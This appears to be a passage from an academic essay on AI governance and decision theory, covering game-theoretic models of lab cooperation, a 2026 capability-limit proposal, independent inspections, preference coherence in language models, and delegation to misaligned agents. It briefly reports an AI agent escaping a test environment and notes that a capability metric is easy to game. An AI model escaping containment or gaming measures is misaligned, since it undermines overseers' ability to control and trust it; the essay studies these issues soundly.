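where q is again the pivotal probability. In groups of five that need three cooperators, with the earlier values of 0.5 for the perceived loss and 0.10 for the cost, φ must be above 0.53. If groups bear less than about half of the harm they cause, cooperation declines however many people already cooperate.

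At φ = 0 the relevant group is the whole world. Everyone succeeds or fails together, and a defector always does better than a cooperator by the cost of cooperating. So no degree of perceived risk can make imitation, in which people copy whoever is doing best, favour cooperation. People who reason about consequences might still cooperate if they thought their own choice would be decisive.

The best defense of small groups is that their norms can spread by example, and LaCroix and Mohseni add that a critical mass of cooperators creates further incentives to join. Examples work less well when harms are shared, because a disaster affects careful and careless laboratories alike, and both benefit if none occurs. Outsiders can see that the careful laboratory stayed in business, so they can learn that following the norm is not too burdensome, but not that it prevents harm.

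Federated agreements are a stronger answer. A government that fines or licenses its laboratories makes them bear more of the harm they cause, which raises φ. Governments then face the same dilemma with one another, since much of the benefit of strict rules goes to other countries. But there are fewer governments than laboratories, and they have powers of enforcement that no professional association has. (LaCroix and Mohseni themselves doubt that simply imposing binding law would work.)

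### The 2026 proposal on capability limits

These differences matter in practice for a proposal from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so it aims to set limits within a race rather than end it.

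The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and passing each one would require evidence of sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In a short commentary under the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, but it could still be developed to include real limits.

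OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already published the company's record on this measure.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This is the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

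The commons model was built for ethical guidelines, and applying it to capability limits goes beyond anything LaCroix and Mohseni propose. Still, its formula helps show why a small number of participants matters. If any one laboratory could cause the feared harm, a limit works only if all of them respect it, so a laboratory that reasons about consequences benefits from complying only if all the others comply. With the same perceived loss and cost as before, each member of a group of five must think every other member at least 67 percent likely to comply. In a group of ten, the figure is 84 percent. A handful of leading developers could reach the required level of trust more easily than 193 states could, provided that no important developer stays outside.

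Cost is harder to keep down. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". If so, private and social incentives do diverge, although a company that wants its rivals to accept limits has a reason to stress the cost. The cost would also be uneven, because the leader would have to stop while a laboratory far below the limit would give up nothing by agreeing to it.

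Kaplan's objections also matter here. A laboratory would give up little by respecting a limit on perplexity alone, because it could keep improving its models by other means. For the same reason, respecting the limit would prevent less harm. Lowering the cost of cooperation, the first of LaCroix and Mohseni's morals, helps only if the norm still prevents the harm it was meant to prevent.

As for perceived risk, Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. LaCroix and Mohseni note that signals can be uninformative or dishonest when sending them takes little or no sacrifice, and that requiring a sacrifice can promote honesty. By that standard, the September pause is better evidence than the statement of how seriously OpenAI takes the danger.

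The race models suggest that publishing capability data could increase risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, laboratories usually take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are, and exchanging perplexity figures gives them that kind of information. They also admit that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. Their game contains no agreements, so it cannot be used to compare the two effects.

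In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, the chance of discovery does not appear in either threshold, because an unsafe developer who is discovered loses one round's benefit but can still win the prize. Losing the benefit of every later round makes no difference either. In a short race, therefore, inspections will deter a laboratory from breaking a limit only if it could lose the prize itself, for instance by losing the right to deploy the model.

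Limited inspection is possible, which counts against Dasdan's view that enforcement in AI is structurally impossible. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material.

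In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Such inspectors could confirm that a laboratory is respecting a limit without telling its rivals how far ahead it is. That would provide much of the assurance an agreement needs while avoiding most of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe, but rivals would have to trust the inspectors' findings without seeing the evidence.

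## How to represent a rational agent: the work with Daniel Herrmann

The models of cooperation treat laboratories as parties with definite beliefs and payoffs, but it is less clear that AI systems fit this description. In a 2025 interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Mohseni said that the "beliefs" and "values" of frontier models are often incoherent, so these models do not look like the rational agents of decision theory. If later systems come closer, this raises the questions of which theory of rational action they will converge on and which they should. Mohseni hopes that the answers would help people forecast and guide AI behaviour even where AI surpasses human abilities. The two answers may differ, just as trial and error and ideal reasoning can lead to different outcomes in his essay on Nash equilibrium.

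### How coherent are language models' preferences?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence with 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most desirable. They paired every version with the same 30 outside statements and had the model choose 20 times for each pair. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same outside statement.

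| | Picks the better of two versions | Never reverses against an outside statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 95.8% | 25.3% |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% |

So the models can nearly always identify the better version, but their other choices are often inconsistent with that ordering. The test is strict, since even a dip from 50 to 48 percent counts as a failure, and most of the curves are close to ones with no reversal. Reasoning helped at every size of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's score. Larger models did not reliably do better, so Ajayi and colleagues dispute an earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence emerges with scale.

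Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, agree with the earlier claim. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the chosen one. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rarer in more capable models.

The absence of cycles is a weak standard, though. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent. These preferences contain no cycle, but a model with a single ranking and some random noise would pick A over C at least 90 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this stricter condition in every model and dataset tested. Mohseni's description therefore still looks right for models of the GPT-5.4 generation, even if cycles are becoming less common.

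### Richness and austerity

Daniel Herrmann is a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill whose 2023 dissertation was called *Naturalizing Decision Theory*. In February 2025 he, Mohseni and the philosopher Ben Levinstein posted *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a paper on what a theory of rational choice should look like if the agent is a physical system like any other.

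They begin by distinguishing decision frameworks, which represent an agent's beliefs and preferences, from decision rules, which specify which act to choose given that representation. People call both "decision theory". Philosophers have argued about rules for decades, but the post is about frameworks.

Subjective naturalism sets two conditions for a framework. Richness means that the model contains every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen". Austerity means that the model contains only what the agent thinks possible. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein offer these conditions as one way to make precise part of the problem of embedded agency, which is how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

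### Savage's framework

Most of economics uses the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It has a set of states, which cover everything outside the agent's control, and a set of consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function u, such that the agent ranks each act f by

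Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Savage's theorem recovers beliefs from preferences alone. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows must think rain more likely. But to compare all events this way, Savage needs the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including assignments that no real act could bring about.

With three states (dry, rain and snow) and four consequences (a pleasant walk, a soaking, a quiet day at home and a nuclear war), there are 4³ = 64 acts, and 37 of them lead to nuclear war in at least one kind of weather. The agent has to rank "war if it snows, a pleasant walk otherwise" against all the other acts even if it is certain that nobody can tie a war to the weather, which breaks austerity.

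Savage's framework also fails the test of richness. Probabilities apply only to states, and the agent's acts are not states, so the agent has no probability for "I will go for a walk", even though it can consider that proposition.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, and Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, developed the alternative in the 1960s. It has only one kind of object, the proposition. "It rains", "I take an umbrella" and "I will be confident of rain by noon" all belong to the same collection, and each has both a probability and a desirability. The central rule is that the desirability of "X or Y", where X and Y cannot both be true, is a weighted average:

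U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose a walker thinks she is 60 percent likely to take an umbrella and that the chance of rain is 40 percent either way:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes umbrella** | probability 0.24, desirability 5 | probability 0.36, desirability 8 |
| **Leaves it** | probability 0.16, desirability 0 | probability 0.24, desirability 10 |

The desirability of taking the umbrella is (0.24 × 5 + 0.36 × 8) / 0.60 = 6.8. The desirability of leaving it is 6, so she should take it. Savage's formula gives the same two numbers, and the frameworks usually agree for everyday choices.

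But the averaging rule also applies to the weather. Rain has a desirability of 3 and dry weather 8.8. If the walker became 90 percent sure that she would take the umbrella, the values of taking it and leaving it would not change, but the desirability of rain would rise to 4.5, because she would be less likely to get wet. Her beliefs about what she will do affect how bad the news of rain would be, and Savage's framework does not represent those beliefs.

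Austerity is a little subtler than the post suggests. If the walker thinks that war and rain could occur together, then "it rains and there is a war, or it is dry and I have a pleasant walk" belongs to the collection. But it only describes a way things might turn out, and she never has to imagine an act that makes war depend on the weather. Jeffrey thought the theory's chief virtue was that it "makes no use of the notion of a gamble".

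Adopting the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't settle which decision rule to use, because both evidential and causal decision theory can work with its propositions. The two rules disagree in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest desirability. Taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both, so the agent should take only the closed box. Causal decision theory considers only what the act can bring about. Because the $1 million is already in the closed box or not, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, which gains the agent an extra $1,000 in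 either case.

### Objections to subjective naturalism

Austerity appears to rule out useful thoughts about what might have been. If an agent is certain that it entered room A, then "I entered room B" is impossible and is excluded from the model. The authors reply that much of this thinking is about the future. Someone who finds that room B held $100 and says "I should have gone into B" is learning which room to choose next time. They concede that not every counterfactual can be reinterpreted this way.

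One commenter argued the point further with two puzzles. Transparent Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, so the agent sees the $1 million before choosing. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, the agent can no longer win the $10,000, and an austere agent sees only a request for $100.

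An agent that foresees the puzzle can commit itself before the toss, while both outcomes are still possible. In a comment elsewhere on the forum, Mohseni said the most sensible account he had come across was a similar one, in which agents modify themselves in anticipation of such problems. Committing in advance does not help an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Anyone who thinks such an agent should still pay has a reason to reject austerity.

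Another objection concerns probability zero. If a physical constant could be any real number in some range, each exact value has a probability of zero, yet one of them is the true value. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework avoids this difficulty by including propositions about ranges, such as "the constant lies between 1.1 and 1.2", however narrow, but none about exact values. Every proposition it includes, other than a contradiction, has a positive probability. The framework therefore omits some propositions that people can apparently consider, such as that the constant is exactly 1.15.

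A commenter proposed a different case that challenges richness itself. An agent wakes on seven days, remembering nothing of the days before, and picks one of two envelopes. After the first day, the money is always in the envelope the agent did not pick the day before. The commenter argued that no probability for "the money is in envelope 1 today" is safe to act on, since an agent that consistently favours either envelope will nearly always be wrong. The authors answer that richness only requires a model to include the beliefs an agent actually has, whether or not they are good, and that "today" first needs a precise meaning. They grant that in some cases of this kind no stable belief may exist.

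One reader suggested that Savage's framework could be rich if the definition of a state were stretched to include the agent's own choices. Game theorists have done this, but it makes the problem with austerity worse. Adding "goes out" or "stays in" to the three kinds of weather gives six states and 4⁶ = 4,096 acts. Some of those acts produce a pleasant walk in a state where the agent stays in.

The most serious difficulty with the Jeffrey–Bolker framework is that it, too, assumes a lot about the agent. Bolker's theorem requires an agent that can rank every pair of propositions in a collection where each proposition divides into more specific ones without end. No finite mind has such a collection, so the standard version goes beyond the agent's own view of the world, which is the authors' objection to Savage. They point out that theorists can weaken the axioms, for example by allowing incomplete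 preferences, while keeping propositions as the objects of preference. A commenter proposed assuming the averaging rule and the laws of probability. The four-cell table above would then be a complete model, but the theorist would be assuming the agent's beliefs rather than deriving them from its preferences.

Even with all the axioms in place, preferences do not fix the probabilities. Suppose everything an agent cares about comes down to whether one good thing or one bad thing happens. These two descriptions produce exactly the same ranking of every proposition:

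| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **First description** | probability 50%, desirability 1 | probability 50%, desirability −1 |
| **Second description** | probability 75%, desirability 2/3 | probability 25%, desirability −2 |

An observer who knows only an agent's preferences cannot tell an even-handed agent from an optimist who greatly fears the bad outcome. Extra conditions, such as unlimited desirabilities or direct judgements of which proposition is likelier, allow only one account of the agent's beliefs. Savage's theorem gives a single account without those conditions, which is an advantage for anyone trying to infer beliefs from behaviour.

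The authors say that the framework does not solve every problem of embedded agency. Herrmann thinks it needs more machinery to represent how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something. The averaging rule shows why. If the walker became certain that she would take the umbrella, leaving it would have probability zero, and calculating its desirability would require dividing by zero. She could no longer compare her options, although both are still open to her.

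### Chance as a pattern in beliefs

If probabilities belong to agents, what do people mean by "the" chance of rain? In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (2025), Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni argue that ordinary reasoning about chance works just as well if chances do not exist. They follow the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

The key idea is exchangeability. Beliefs about a series of events are exchangeable if only the number of each outcome matters to their probability and the order does not. Imagine someone drawing marbles from an urn who always expects red next with probability

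(reds so far + 1) / (draws so far + 2).

The probability of red, blue, red is then ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12, and so is the probability of blue, red, red. The formula doesn't treat the draws as independent, because the person learns from them. After a hundred reds in a row, it gives a probability of 101/102 for another red.

The formula contains no hidden chance, yet it yields exactly the expectations of someone who believes that the urn has a fixed chance of red, considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start, and updates by Bayes' rule. De Finetti proved that any exchangeable beliefs about an infinite series match the beliefs of someone who is uncertain about a fixed chance. A doctor who gives a treatment a 60 percent chance of success can therefore be summarising what she has learned from past patients, without attributing a special physical property to the drug.

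The theorem fails for finite series. If an urn holds one red and one blue marble, red-then-blue and blue-then-red are equally likely, so the beliefs are exchangeable. But after a red draw, the next marble is certain to be blue, and uncertainty about a fixed chance could not produce that expectation. When a reader raised the issue, Herrmann replied that the mismatch shrinks as the series grows.

A stronger objection is that the title claims more than the argument supports. The argument shows that people can reason statistically without assuming that chances exist in the world, but such chances could still exist, and quantum mechanics may well include some. Herrmann largely agreed, writing that the theorem does not rule out real chances, and that they are fundamental in some versions of quantum theory while other versions are fully deterministic. The conclusion about statistical reasoning is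 sound, but more modest than the title.

The authors also speculate that the theorem may help explain transformers, the networks behind language models. A system trained only to predict what it observes might come to use hidden quantities, as the urn-watcher seems to use a chance. It might then mistake those quantities for real things, as people have done with chance.

### When to let someone else decide

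Mohseni also co-wrote posts in *Deference and Delegation*, a 2025 series about when to rely on someone else's judgement. The series informally presents results that Levinstein, Kevin Dorst, Bernhard Salow and others published in 2021. Its central idea is that deferring to people means preferring to let them decide on one's behalf.

The usual principle, Reflection, is that someone who learns an expert's probability for a claim should adopt it. This principle fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose Ann does not know whether Bob or Carol is the expert, and Bob is 80 percent sure that he is. If Ann supposes that Bob is the expert, then by Reflection she should be 80 percent sure that he is, but by logic she should be certain.

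The replacement, Total Trust, requires only that one's estimates move with the expert's. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E(X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is one's own estimate. If the set of possibilities is finite, this condition holds for every quantity exactly when one would hand the expert any decision at all, provided that the expert shares one's goals.

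Most real expertise is limited to a subject. *Local Trust* (2025) applies the condition to a single question and adds its mirror image, that one's own estimate is at most t when the expert's is. The example is a weather forecaster:

| Forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

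It rains 40 percent of the time overall. When the forecast is at least 75 percent, it rains 75 percent of the time, so she meets the condition at that threshold, and also at the others. Reflection fails because a listener who hears a forecast of exactly 75 percent should give rain a probability of 70 percent.

One example is a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it does not. Someone who knows only the 40 percent average will refuse the bet and earn nothing. The forecaster would accept whenever her forecast is 75 or 100 percent, and would earn $1.20 on average. Someone who hears the forecast and then decides will accept only at 100 percent, and will earn about $1.87 on average. So delegating can be better than deciding alone, and hearing the forecast before deciding can be better still. The authors connect this to the problem of using an expert's superior knowledge while keeping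 oversight.

A reader objected that the listener in this example knows more about the forecaster's reliability than the forecaster does. The authors accept this. A forecaster can be an expert on rain without being an expert on her own reliability. But the advantage of listening first depends on the listener's extra knowledge, and people who consult someone far more expert than themselves will often lack it.

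### Delegating to an agent with different goals

Total Trust assumes shared goals, the assumption most in doubt for AI. Herrmann and Levinstein dropped this assumption in later work without Mohseni. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that handing an agent every possible decision is rational only under near-perfect alignment. The person delegating would have to agree with the agent's preferences among acts after learning exactly what it believes and wants.

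Delegating particular kinds of decision is less demanding, since better information can make up for different goals. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the owner can open it or leave it shut. Opening it is worth 2 on average. A helper can first rule out one of the two wrong values. If the helper wanted exactly what the owner wants, delegating would be worth 2.33. But the helper values an open box either 4 more or 3 less than the owner does, with equal probability, and this brings the figure down to 1.92. The owner should keep the decision, though only just. (The paper's own scores make the gap look much larger, because the helper's total leaves out two correct choices.)

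Whether an agent is worth using can also depend on its reach, the range of options open to it. A misaligned agent may be worth using if it has access to much better options, while even an agent with perfect goals may not be if its options are much worse.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, and they acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks may not. They argue that their negative result still holds, because universal delegation can only be harder to justify when the agent is opaque. Their more permissive result is less secure because it depends on estimating how an agent will choose in a given context, which is difficult if the agent's preference between two options changes with the other options it is considering.
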